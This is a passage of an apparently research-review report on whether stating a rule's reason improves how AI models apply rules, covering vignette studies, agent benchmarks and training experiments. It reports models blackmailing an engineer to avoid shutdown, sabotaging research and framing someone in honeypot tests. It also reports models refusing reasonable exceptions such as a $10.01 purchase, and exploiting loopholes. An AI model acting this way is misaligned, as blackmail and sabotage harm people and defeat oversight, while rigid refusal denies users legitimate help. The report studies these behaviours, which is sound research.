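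OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified the rule in 97.3% of computer tasks but completed only 57.7% of them correctly. With the robot, it identified 98.0% of the rules but completed only 19.6% of the tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker model, answered every question about the robot rules correctly but succeeded in only 5.9% of the robot tasks.

The gap overstates how often agents understand a rule and then neglect it. Picking a rule from a list of options is easier than working it out unaided, and many tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to the rule. The robot tasks require precise movements, and the hard computer tasks involve long workflows across several applications. With written rules, GPT-6 Astra completed 88.9% of the easy computer tasks and 51.4% of the hard ones.

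Even so, if an agent already identifies 97% of the rules, a better explanation can improve its understanding of at most the remaining 3%. It could still help in other ways, such as by making the agent more likely to follow a rule throughout a long task. ICLWorld cannot test this because none of its prompts gives a reason for a rule. Most of its rules are arbitrary by design, so they have no real purpose to state.

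Rules without reasons did carry over to new applications. When Liu and colleagues moved 37 computer tasks to applications with a different layout and visual style, the average success rate of the two strongest agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, stayed within three points of its earlier level. The new applications are a new domain, like the shop's concert tickets, rather than an unforeseen case, like the $250 store credit.

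### What a test of reasons alone would require

None of these four studies varies only the stated reason in a model's instructions. ModerationBench comes closest, but its rationale comes with 88 rules. To isolate the reason, researchers could take the Bluesky prompt with labels and details and add one sentence to each label stating its purpose. A control prompt would attach the same sentences to the wrong labels to keep the length and vocabulary the same. Researchers would then separately score the posts whose labels are determined by the definitions and details and the posts whose labels are left open, which would give both values of Δ that *G* requires.

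Such a test needs a much larger number of difficult cases than the random posts provide. If adding the reasons changes whether the model is right on 10% of the open cases, the standard error of the difference is √(0.1/*n*) for *n* cases, by the formula for paired comparisons used earlier. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points requires a standard error of at most about 1.8 points, or roughly 310 open cases. The reference answers would also have to come from people who knew the purpose of each label, since annotators who followed only the definitions would have no basis for deciding these cases.

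## Cases where a rule's wording and its purpose conflict

ModerationBench contained few hard posts, and people often disagreed about those. In experiments on how people interpret rules, researchers avoid this shortage by inventing cases. They use a common kind of unforeseen case, in which a rule's wording and purpose lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs because noisy pets disturb its customers. The rule's wording excludes a quiet guide dog and admits a squawking parrot, although its purpose supports doing the opposite.

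Legal philosophers have argued about such cases for more than sixty years. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) explains that followers of H. L. A. Hart think a rule's text is at least sometimes enough to decide whether it covers a case, while followers of Lon Fuller think nobody can understand a rule without its purpose. Fuller's best-known example is a ban on vehicles in a park, which, read literally, would keep out a truck that serves as a war memorial.

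### One rule in four stories

Experimenters study this dispute with short stories that separately vary whether someone breaks a rule's wording and whether they defeat its purpose. In one, a restaurant owner has posted the rule "No Dogs Permitted" to prevent noisy interruptions by unruly pets.

| | Purpose defeated | Purpose not defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Wording broken | Joe brings his unruly dog | Derek, who is blind, brings his well-trained guide dog |
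| Wording not broken | Bill brings his naughty pet monkey | Steve has dinner with colleagues |

After each story, the participant rates a sentence such as "Derek broke the rule" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In an invented example, the average ratings are 6.5 for Joe, 4.5 for Derek, 3.5 for Bill and 1.5 for Steve. The effect of wording is the average for Joe and Derek minus the average for Bill and Steve, or 5.5 − 2.5 = 3 points. The effect of purpose is the average for Joe and Bill minus the average for Derek and Steve, or 5 − 3 = 2 points. Someone who looked only at the wording would rate the four 7, 7, 1 and 1, so the effect of wording would be 6 points and the effect of purpose zero.

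### Published stories and new ones

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, ran five experiments with such vignettes on 13 models to test whether the models can apply rules or only reproduce answers from published studies in their training data.

In Study 1A, 115 people and 240 runs each of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B rated four rules in all four versions. The rules banned dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes in an apartment and the shooting of wild animals. Some participants and runs received the published vignettes, and the others received matching ones that the researchers wrote after the models' training cutoffs. In the new restaurant story, the notice reads "Dogs are forbidden" and a noisy parrot replaces the monkey.

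Wording and purpose both affected every model's ratings. The table gives the size of each effect in points on the seven-point scale, with the models' figures shown as ranges across the four models.

| Effect | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, people | 3.08 | 2.78 |
| Wording, models | 3.08 to 4.2 | 2.62 to 3.54 |
| Purpose, models | 1.7 to 2.56 | 2.43 to 3.19 |

A rule's purpose affected the models more in the new stories than in the published ones, which is hard to explain if the models were only repeating memorized answers. However, the new stories keep the same four rules and change the details. A model that had learned from published studies that guide dogs are a classic exception could apply that to Louis, who brings a service dog in the new version. So the experiment shows that models can handle new sentences, but it is weaker evidence that they can handle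 new rules.

The researchers had predicted that the two sets would produce the same results, but people and all four models gave wording more weight in the published stories. Nunes and colleagues regard this as further evidence of the models' competence, because the models reacted to a subtle difference between the sets as people did. They acknowledge that the difference among people was small (0.3 points, *p* = 0.036). The ends of the models' range fell by 0.5 and 0.7 points, so part of the models' greater reliance on wording in the published stories could come from having seen them before. This experiment cannot separate that effect from whatever people reacted to.

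### Changing the system prompt and the scale

Study 1B repeated the test with smaller, newer models: GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3. Nunes and colleagues used four system prompts (instructions that come before the user's text), ranging from one sentence to a longer version with detailed rules about answer format. They also reversed the scale in half the runs, so that 1 meant "strongly agree". A model that favoured high numbers for some stories would then have given the opposite verdict.

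These changes affected the ratings, but wording and purpose still mattered under every prompt and with both scales. Wording had an estimated effect of 1.75 to 2.72 points and purpose 0.80 to 1.19, so wording counted for roughly twice as much. All four models again gave more weight to wording in the published stories than in the new ones, although by then the new ones were online too. Many of Gemini 3 Flash's runs gave no valid answer to an attention check, and the researchers lost 39% of its possible ratings.

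The paper also compares each model's average ratings with the human averages. The lowest correlation was 0.775 and the median was 0.91. However, a model can reach a high correlation without using the purpose. If people gave the invented ratings above (6.5, 4.5, 3.5 and 1.5), a model that based its ratings only on wording and answered 7, 7, 1 and 1 would correlate with them at 3/√13, or 0.83. The separate effect of purpose is better evidence that the models took it into account.

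### Time pressure and reasoning effort

People rely more on a rule's purpose when they have to answer quickly and more on its wording when they have time to reflect. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues attribute this to reflection weakening moral intuitions (*Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, 2022). Nunes and colleagues told models either that they had only 4 seconds to answer or that they had to reflect for 15 seconds, but these instructions did not change how much computation the models could use.

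GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 ignored the reminder, but Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not. Under the 4-second reminder, Claude judged that the rule was broken in 89% of the cases that violated only its wording and 18% of those that defeated only its purpose. For Gemini, the figures were 54% and 46%. Both models took account of the purpose, but Claude usually followed the wording, while Gemini split about evenly between the two.

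All four smaller models reacted to the reminders. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same direction as people, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave purpose more weight when told to reflect. These shifts often disappeared when the system prompt or the scale changed.

Nunes and colleagues then varied how much GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS 120B reasoned before answering. Wording and purpose affected all five models' verdicts at every reasoning level. More reasoning reduced the effect of wording on Sonnet 5's verdicts from 0.79 to 0.69 on a yes-or-no scale, and GPT-OSS found fewer violations at the medium and high levels than at the low level. They found no clear change in the other three models, but with 60 runs per level they could have missed a small one.

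They also read a small sample of the models' written reasoning, most of it from GPT-OSS. The reasoning tended to focus on the rule's wording, even when only its purpose had been defeated, and seldom mentioned the purpose. It therefore did not fully explain the verdicts, as in Zheng and colleagues' list puzzles.

### Judging a violation and making an exception

The vignettes do not show what a model would do if it had to apply the rule itself, because a person can believe that Derek broke the rule and still give him a table. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) tested whether 13 models and 303 people would apply a rule or make an exception. In one scenario, a shop accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that was torn when it arrived. Of the people, 72.7% would process the return, while the models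 refused in the vast majority of cases.

In another scenario, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Most people (92.3%) would buy it, while the models almost always refused. Instructing models to reason within an ethical framework barely helped. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to consider consequences, it argued that the friend might be upset about the extra cent. Asking GPT-4o mini for step-by-step moral reasoning reduced the average gap between its refusal rate and the human rate from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

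The researchers tested ten scenarios at six levels of severity each and report that people refused less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations. That count somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because a model that always refuses counts as stricter even when most people also refuse. For example, 90.6% of people refused when a delivery address was 15 miles outside the permitted area. The shirt and flour scenarios are better evidence, because the models went against a clear human majority there.

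These results do not contradict those of Nunes and colleagues, because the vignettes in that study state the rule's purpose and the shirt policy does not. The shop presumably wants to avoid paying for damage that customers cause, and a sentence saying so might have changed the models' decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tried ethical frameworks, step-by-step reasoning and further training, but they did not try adding the policy's purpose.

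Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, came closer with a system prompt that tells the model to work out the intent behind a request, decide whether the rule is a hard constraint or a soft guideline, and weigh the consequences of breaking it. GPT-4o made the expected decision in 19 of 20 scenarios with this prompt, 16 with the question alone and 15 when asked to think step by step. The three-scenario gain over the question alone could easily be chance (a paired sign test gives a *p*-value of at least 0.25). Khan also set the expected answers himself. In the one scenario where the new prompt failed, a user asked a home assistant to disable a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance. The model refused, and Khan prefers that refusal to the answer he had set.

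In all 20 scenarios a rule conflicts with common sense, so the test cannot show whether the prompt also makes a model break rules that it should follow. The prompt also gives no reason for any particular rule and instead instructs the model to supply one.

Models sometimes break a rule to prevent harm. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) used 264 scenarios in which following a rule harms someone else. Without reasoning, Llama 3.1 put 85% of its probability on breaking the rule to protect that person. Reasoning lowered this by 5 points, and most of that probability moved to contacting whoever could approve an exception. For OLMo 3, another open model, reasoning lowered the probability of breaking the rule by 7.6 points. So whether a model departs from a rule depends on the model and on what is at stake. Claude and GPT models wrote and checked all the scenarios, which may make the harm easier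 for another model to recognize than it would be in practice.

A model can also recognize what someone meant without acting on it. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) gave models system instructions that competed with an ambiguous user request. Some models chose the reading of the request that suited their instructions, even though they could reason about the ambiguity.

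### What the vignettes leave open

The vignette experiments show that models consider a rule's purpose when the story includes it. Because every vignette included the purpose, the experiments do not show whether adding a reason to a rule changes the verdict. A model might infer the purpose of a dog ban on its own, since restaurants commonly have such rules. In that case, by Hase and Bansal's condition, stating the reason would add nothing.

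Flanagan and colleagues found that people departed most from a rule's wording when they could infer its purpose from the text, which suggests that people don't always need to be told the purpose. They followed the wording more when the character in the story knew the text but not the purpose. These results don't show how a model would apply an unfamiliar company policy whose purpose is hard to guess.

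The vignettes also cannot show whether a verdict is the one the rule's author wanted, because they compare it with the average person's verdict, which depends on which people one asks. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case and found that it followed precedent and was not swayed by a sympathetic defendant. Law students had done the same in that experiment, but professional judges had done the opposite. Changing the prompt did not make GPT-4o decide more like the judges.

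*PolicyBank* (2026) contains an example in which the rule-writer's intention is clear. A company's policy mentions compensation for delays only for customers who want to change their booking, but the company meant to compensate everyone affected. An agent that follows the wording will refuse compensation to a customer who only reports a delay. The company's intention determines the correct verdict here, and a survey of what most people would decide could only approximate it.

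### The missing experiment

To test a stated reason, one could give the same rule to two invented restaurant owners with different purposes. One wants to avoid noise, and the other has a cook who is severely allergic to dogs. Each owner's purpose determines the correct verdicts in advance:

| Who arrives | Owner who wants quiet | Owner with the allergic cook |
|---|---|---|
| Guest with a barking dog | refuse | refuse |
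| Guest with a silent dog | admit | refuse |
| Guest with a squawking parrot | refuse | admit |
| Guest with no animal | admit | admit |

With only "No dogs" in the prompt, a model can't tell the owners apart. Whatever it decides about the silent dog will be right for one owner and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on the two middle rows. A model that becomes more lenient whenever it reads a reason will also score 50%, because it will admit the silent dog for both owners. To score higher, a model has to use the content of the reason.

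Each case would appear in four prompts: the rule alone, the rule with the owner's true reason, the rule with the other owner's reason, and the rule with an unrelated sentence of the same length. The unrelated sentence is needed because other text in a prompt can change a verdict by itself. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that models judged a rule to be violated less often when they saw it among the full set of 57 rules than when they saw it alone.

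The results for the owner who wants quiet might look like this, with invented percentages. The rule's wording and purpose agree in ordinary cases, such as the barking dog, and disagree in conflict cases, such as the parrot.

| Text after the rule | Accuracy on ordinary cases | Accuracy on conflict cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 | 50 |
| An unrelated sentence | 94 | 52 |
| The true reason (noise) | 90 | 70 |
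| The misleading reason (allergy) | 95 | 30 |

With the true reason, Δ is +20 points on conflict cases and −5 on ordinary ones, so *G* is 25. The loss on ordinary cases could arise if the model admits a barking dog because its owner promises it will settle down. Compared with the unrelated sentence, the changes are +18 and −4, so most of the effect comes from the information the reason gives about the rule's purpose.

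Whether the reason is worth adding depends on how common conflicts are. If a share *c* of all cases are conflicts, the overall change in accuracy is

20*c* − 5(1 − *c*) = 25*c* − 5

This is zero when *c* is 0.2, so including the reason helps overall only if more than 20% of cases are conflicts. In general, the break-even share of conflicts is the loss on ordinary cases divided by *G*.

| Share of conflict cases | Accuracy without the reason | Accuracy with the reason | Change |
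|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.75 | 89.0 | −3.75 |
| 20% | 86.0 | 86.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 72.5 | 80.0 | +7.5 |

The share of conflict cases in a benchmark can therefore decide its result. Half of the stories in a two-by-two vignette design are conflict cases, as are all of Khan's scenarios. With these figures, including the reason would raise accuracy on both tests but lower it in a restaurant where one guest in twenty is a conflict case.

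The break-even share also changes if some mistakes are worse than others. If a mistake on a conflict case is four times as bad as one on an ordinary case, giving the reason helps on net once conflicts exceed about 6% of cases. If mistakes on ordinary cases are four times as bad, conflicts must exceed 50%. If all mistakes are equally bad but one in four stated reasons is misleading, perhaps because the policy's writer did not know its original purpose, the average gain on conflict cases falls to 10 points, the average loss on ordinary cases falls to 3.75, and the break-even share rises to about 27%.

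Estimating the break-even share requires more ordinary cases than the existing studies suggest. If the reason changes whether the model is right on 10% of ordinary cases, a test with 250 of them measures the 5-point loss with a standard error of 2 points. The break-even share would be 13% if the true loss were 3 points and 26% if it were 7. The share of conflicts among real cases cannot be estimated from a benchmark of invented stories. A restaurant or a company would have to estimate it from a random sample of its own past cases, with the rule's author deciding the right verdict in each.

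## Reasons learned in training compared with reasons read in a prompt

No experiment with prompts or agents has yet varied only a rule's stated reason, so the claim that reasons generalize better than bare rules often rests on training experiments. In these, the model is trained on many examples that contain the reason, which adjusts its weights to make such text more likely. The reason is not in the prompt when the model answers. Anthropic ran and reported the clearest of these experiments, using its own models.

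### Refusals with and without ethical reasoning

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give a model a tempting chance to do wrong. In the best-known one, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that a man named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him by threatening to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the post.

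The main experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three honeypots, scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, the model misbehaved 22% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues then generated thousands of similar scenarios, collected the model's responses, and kept only those in which it resisted the temptation. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%.

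For another training set, the researchers added a system prompt while collecting the responses. The most effective version told the model to oppose deception, work openly within established rules, and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted this prompt before training, so the model learned only from the responses, which discussed the model's ethics and values more. This lowered the rate to about 3%.

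| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one transcript, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold and explains why the grid's operators and leadership should set it. Training on this small dataset worked as well as training on one 28 times larger that closely resembled the test.

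The model trained on advice also misbehaved least on a broader automated assessment, while training on refusals in honeypots had not improved such scores. This is the best evidence in the post that the training generalized to unforeseen cases.

### What else differed between the training sets

The drop from 15% to 3% can't be attributed to the added reasons alone, because the behaviour in the responses could have changed too. Anthropic's shorter post describes the better responses as rewritten to include deliberation, which could have left the behaviour unchanged, but according to the longer post, the researchers sampled new responses under the added system prompt. In one sample response, the model refuses to falsify data, lists its obligations, and plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels.

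The plain refusals also contain reasons. In a sample transcript without the added prompt, the model declines to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity. The experiment therefore compares responses that differ in how much reasoning they contain and what kind. The 3% is the best result from seven such system prompts, so it is probably slightly too low, but the gap to 15% is too wide for this to explain.

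Reasons alone may not have made the difference. Claude drafted the advice under a system prompt that encouraged it to follow its constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should think and behave. It then rewrote each draft with the relevant section of the constitution in view. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate was 19%, barely below the 22% without any added training. The drafts presumably gave reasons too, so the rewriting did more than add them. It may have improved the reasons, the advice, or both.

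Kutasov and colleagues checked the effect of the amount of data by cutting the datasets to exactly 8,000 transcripts each, and the results were similar. But they did not train on responses with mismatched or irrelevant reasons, a control that has often changed the interpretation of prompt experiments. They also did not test a model that only read the reasons in its prompt. Running the honeypot tests on Sonnet 4 with the added system prompt and no further training would have shown how much the training contributed.

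Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, this is weak evidence of generalization because Anthropic had trained both on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data.

### Control sentences in a smaller experiment

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), who were not part of that team, have since added some of the missing controls on a much smaller scale. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, they trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 150 solved maths problems with the final answer in a box. They wanted the model to box all its answers, including those to requests for gift ideas or technical help. They then trained other copies on the same solutions with one fixed sentence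 in front of each.

| Sentence before each solution | Non-maths answers in a box |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| Various sentences with no bearing on the task | 21.5 to 24.7% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems" | 62.5% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |

The sentence about boxing worked best, but the unrelated sentences produced between 13% and 62% of its gain. De la Fuente and Conmy cannot fully explain this, but they suspect that the sentence about "a larger set of problems" leads the model to treat any question as a problem that needs a formatted answer. Without these controls, the entire 84-point gain would have seemed to come from the meaning of the boxing sentence.

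The paper calls the winning sentence a reason, but in this report's terms it is a rule, because it doesn't explain why answers belong in a box. The experiment shows that a rule can make a format generalize further than examples can, which is a different claim from Anthropic's.

Part of the gain also seems to come from text that the model reads. Even when the boxed answers contributed nothing to training, the model boxed 97.4% of its non-maths answers. It had apparently learned to write the rule and then follow it. Putting the rule at the start of an untrained model's answer also made boxing more likely.

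A second experiment came closer to varying only the reason. For 500 everyday questions involving animals, GPT-4.1 wrote responses that gave the same advice but different justifications. For example, one response recommends moving a harmless spider outdoors because the spider may be able to suffer, and the other because doing so avoids a mess. Models trained on the animal-welfare reasons expressed more concern for animals on 200 new prompts than models trained on the practical reasons.

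That result is less informative than it sounds, because the score measured how much concern for animals a response showed. A model that had learned to mention suffering would score higher even if it made the same recommendations as the other model. A more direct test would score recommendations in cases where practical and welfare reasons conflict. For example, if killing an insect were cleaner than moving it, only the welfare reason would favour moving it, so the model's choice would show whether it had learned to use that reason.

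### The same facts in a prompt and in the weights

None of these experiments gives a model the same material both in training and in a prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) does this with invented facts. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of statements or put the statements in its prompt, then tested what it could infer from them. Most of the datasets used nonsense words, so the model could not already know the answers.

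| Inference | Statement given | What the test required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal, invented celebrities | Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film | naming her from the description | prompt nearly perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| Reversal, nonsense words | "femp are more dangerous than glon" | glon are less dangerous than femp | prompt better, by a smaller margin |
| Syllogism | all glon are yomp, and all troff are glon | all troff are yomp | prompt much better, fine-tuning somewhat above chance |
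| New category | only which larger category it belongs to | everything that follows from this | difficult both ways, prompt barely better |
| New procedure | examples of an invented operation on formulas | applying it to new combinations | prompt better, mainly with few examples |

Models can reverse a statement more easily when they read it in the prompt than when they learn it in training. Fine-tuning on "Daphne Barrington is the director of" followed by a film title makes the description more probable after the name, but does not directly make the name more probable after the description. When the statement is in the prompt, the model can use it in either direction. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing on the celebrity test because it gave higher probability to other names that it had seen after descriptions in training.

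Prompting did not always beat fine-tuning. On syllogisms, a smaller version of the model did better with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also handled some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger network of related facts. On the invented procedure, more examples improved fine-tuning but hardly changed the results of prompting. The study was limited to Gemini 1.5 models, and its nonsense words may have made long prompts harder to use. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, prompting became less accurate.

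A stated reason should work much like these syllogisms. "Large payouts need a second check" and "store credit is a payout" together imply that the $250 store credit needs a second check, and a model can combine them more easily if both are in the prompt. But in an unforeseen case, the model may know only that store credit is a kind of payout. The test with new categories is closer to that situation, and reading the facts in a prompt helped little in that test. All these tests also concern facts with one correct conclusion, whereas a purpose often has to be weighed against a rule's wording.

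### Training data written with the help of a prompt

Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning generalized fairly narrowly, while Kutasov and colleagues found that it can generalize to quite different situations. The training data probably explain part of the difference. Lampinen and colleagues also had a model read the documents in its prompt and write out rephrasings and conclusions, which they added to the training set. Fine-tuning then did much better, and in many cases it beat putting the documents in the prompt. Anthropic's rewriting step is similar. Claude read a section of the constitution and wrote out what it implied for a particular dilemma.

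The tests also require different things of the models. Before the extra training, models that chose blackmail could write that their plan "could be considered blackmail" and carry it out anyway. They already knew that blackmail is wrong, so the training mostly had to change how much weight they gave that fact. Lampinen and colleagues' models needed a fact they could not have known.

A prompt used during training can also change what the model learns. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual errors and then tested whether they would admit to hidden objectives. Their honesty carried over less when the system prompt during training told them to admit errors, and more when it described an uncompromisingly honest character.

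The narrow instruction may have weakened the effect because it left the model little to learn. The usual training loss for a word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that word. Suppose the model gives the desired admission a probability of 0.05, for a loss of about 3.0. If an instruction in the prompt raises that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1. This does not explain why the honest character helped, and *Spilling the Beans* concludes that such prompts probably need case-by-case tuning.

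Behaviour in context also only partly predicts the effects of training. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained open models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, and measured how each model's adherence to 66 values changed. They then tried to predict these side effects from the original models. The similarity of the values' written descriptions predicted almost nothing, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the models' internal activity while they applied the values in context raised the correlation to 0.45, about half the highest score any such comparison could reach.

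Training on reasons can also have drawbacks that a prompt does not. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained a small model on animal-welfare or self-preservation reasons written by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond's science questions fell from about 73% to between 57% and 60%. When the model had rewritten the reasons in its own words, accuracy fell only to between 67% and 69%. The questions were unrelated to animal welfare or self-preservation, but the changed weights still affected the answers.

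However, training does not affect a model's behavior equally on every prompt. Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research in a honeypot when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A reason in a prompt affects only that prompt, where it competes with goals, documents and instructions from other people, such as the company policy in the job interview experiment. We therefore can't use Anthropic's drop from 22% to 3% to predict how much one sentence of explanation in a prompt will help, or He and colleagues' gains from explanations on misleading questions to predict the effect of training on those explanations.
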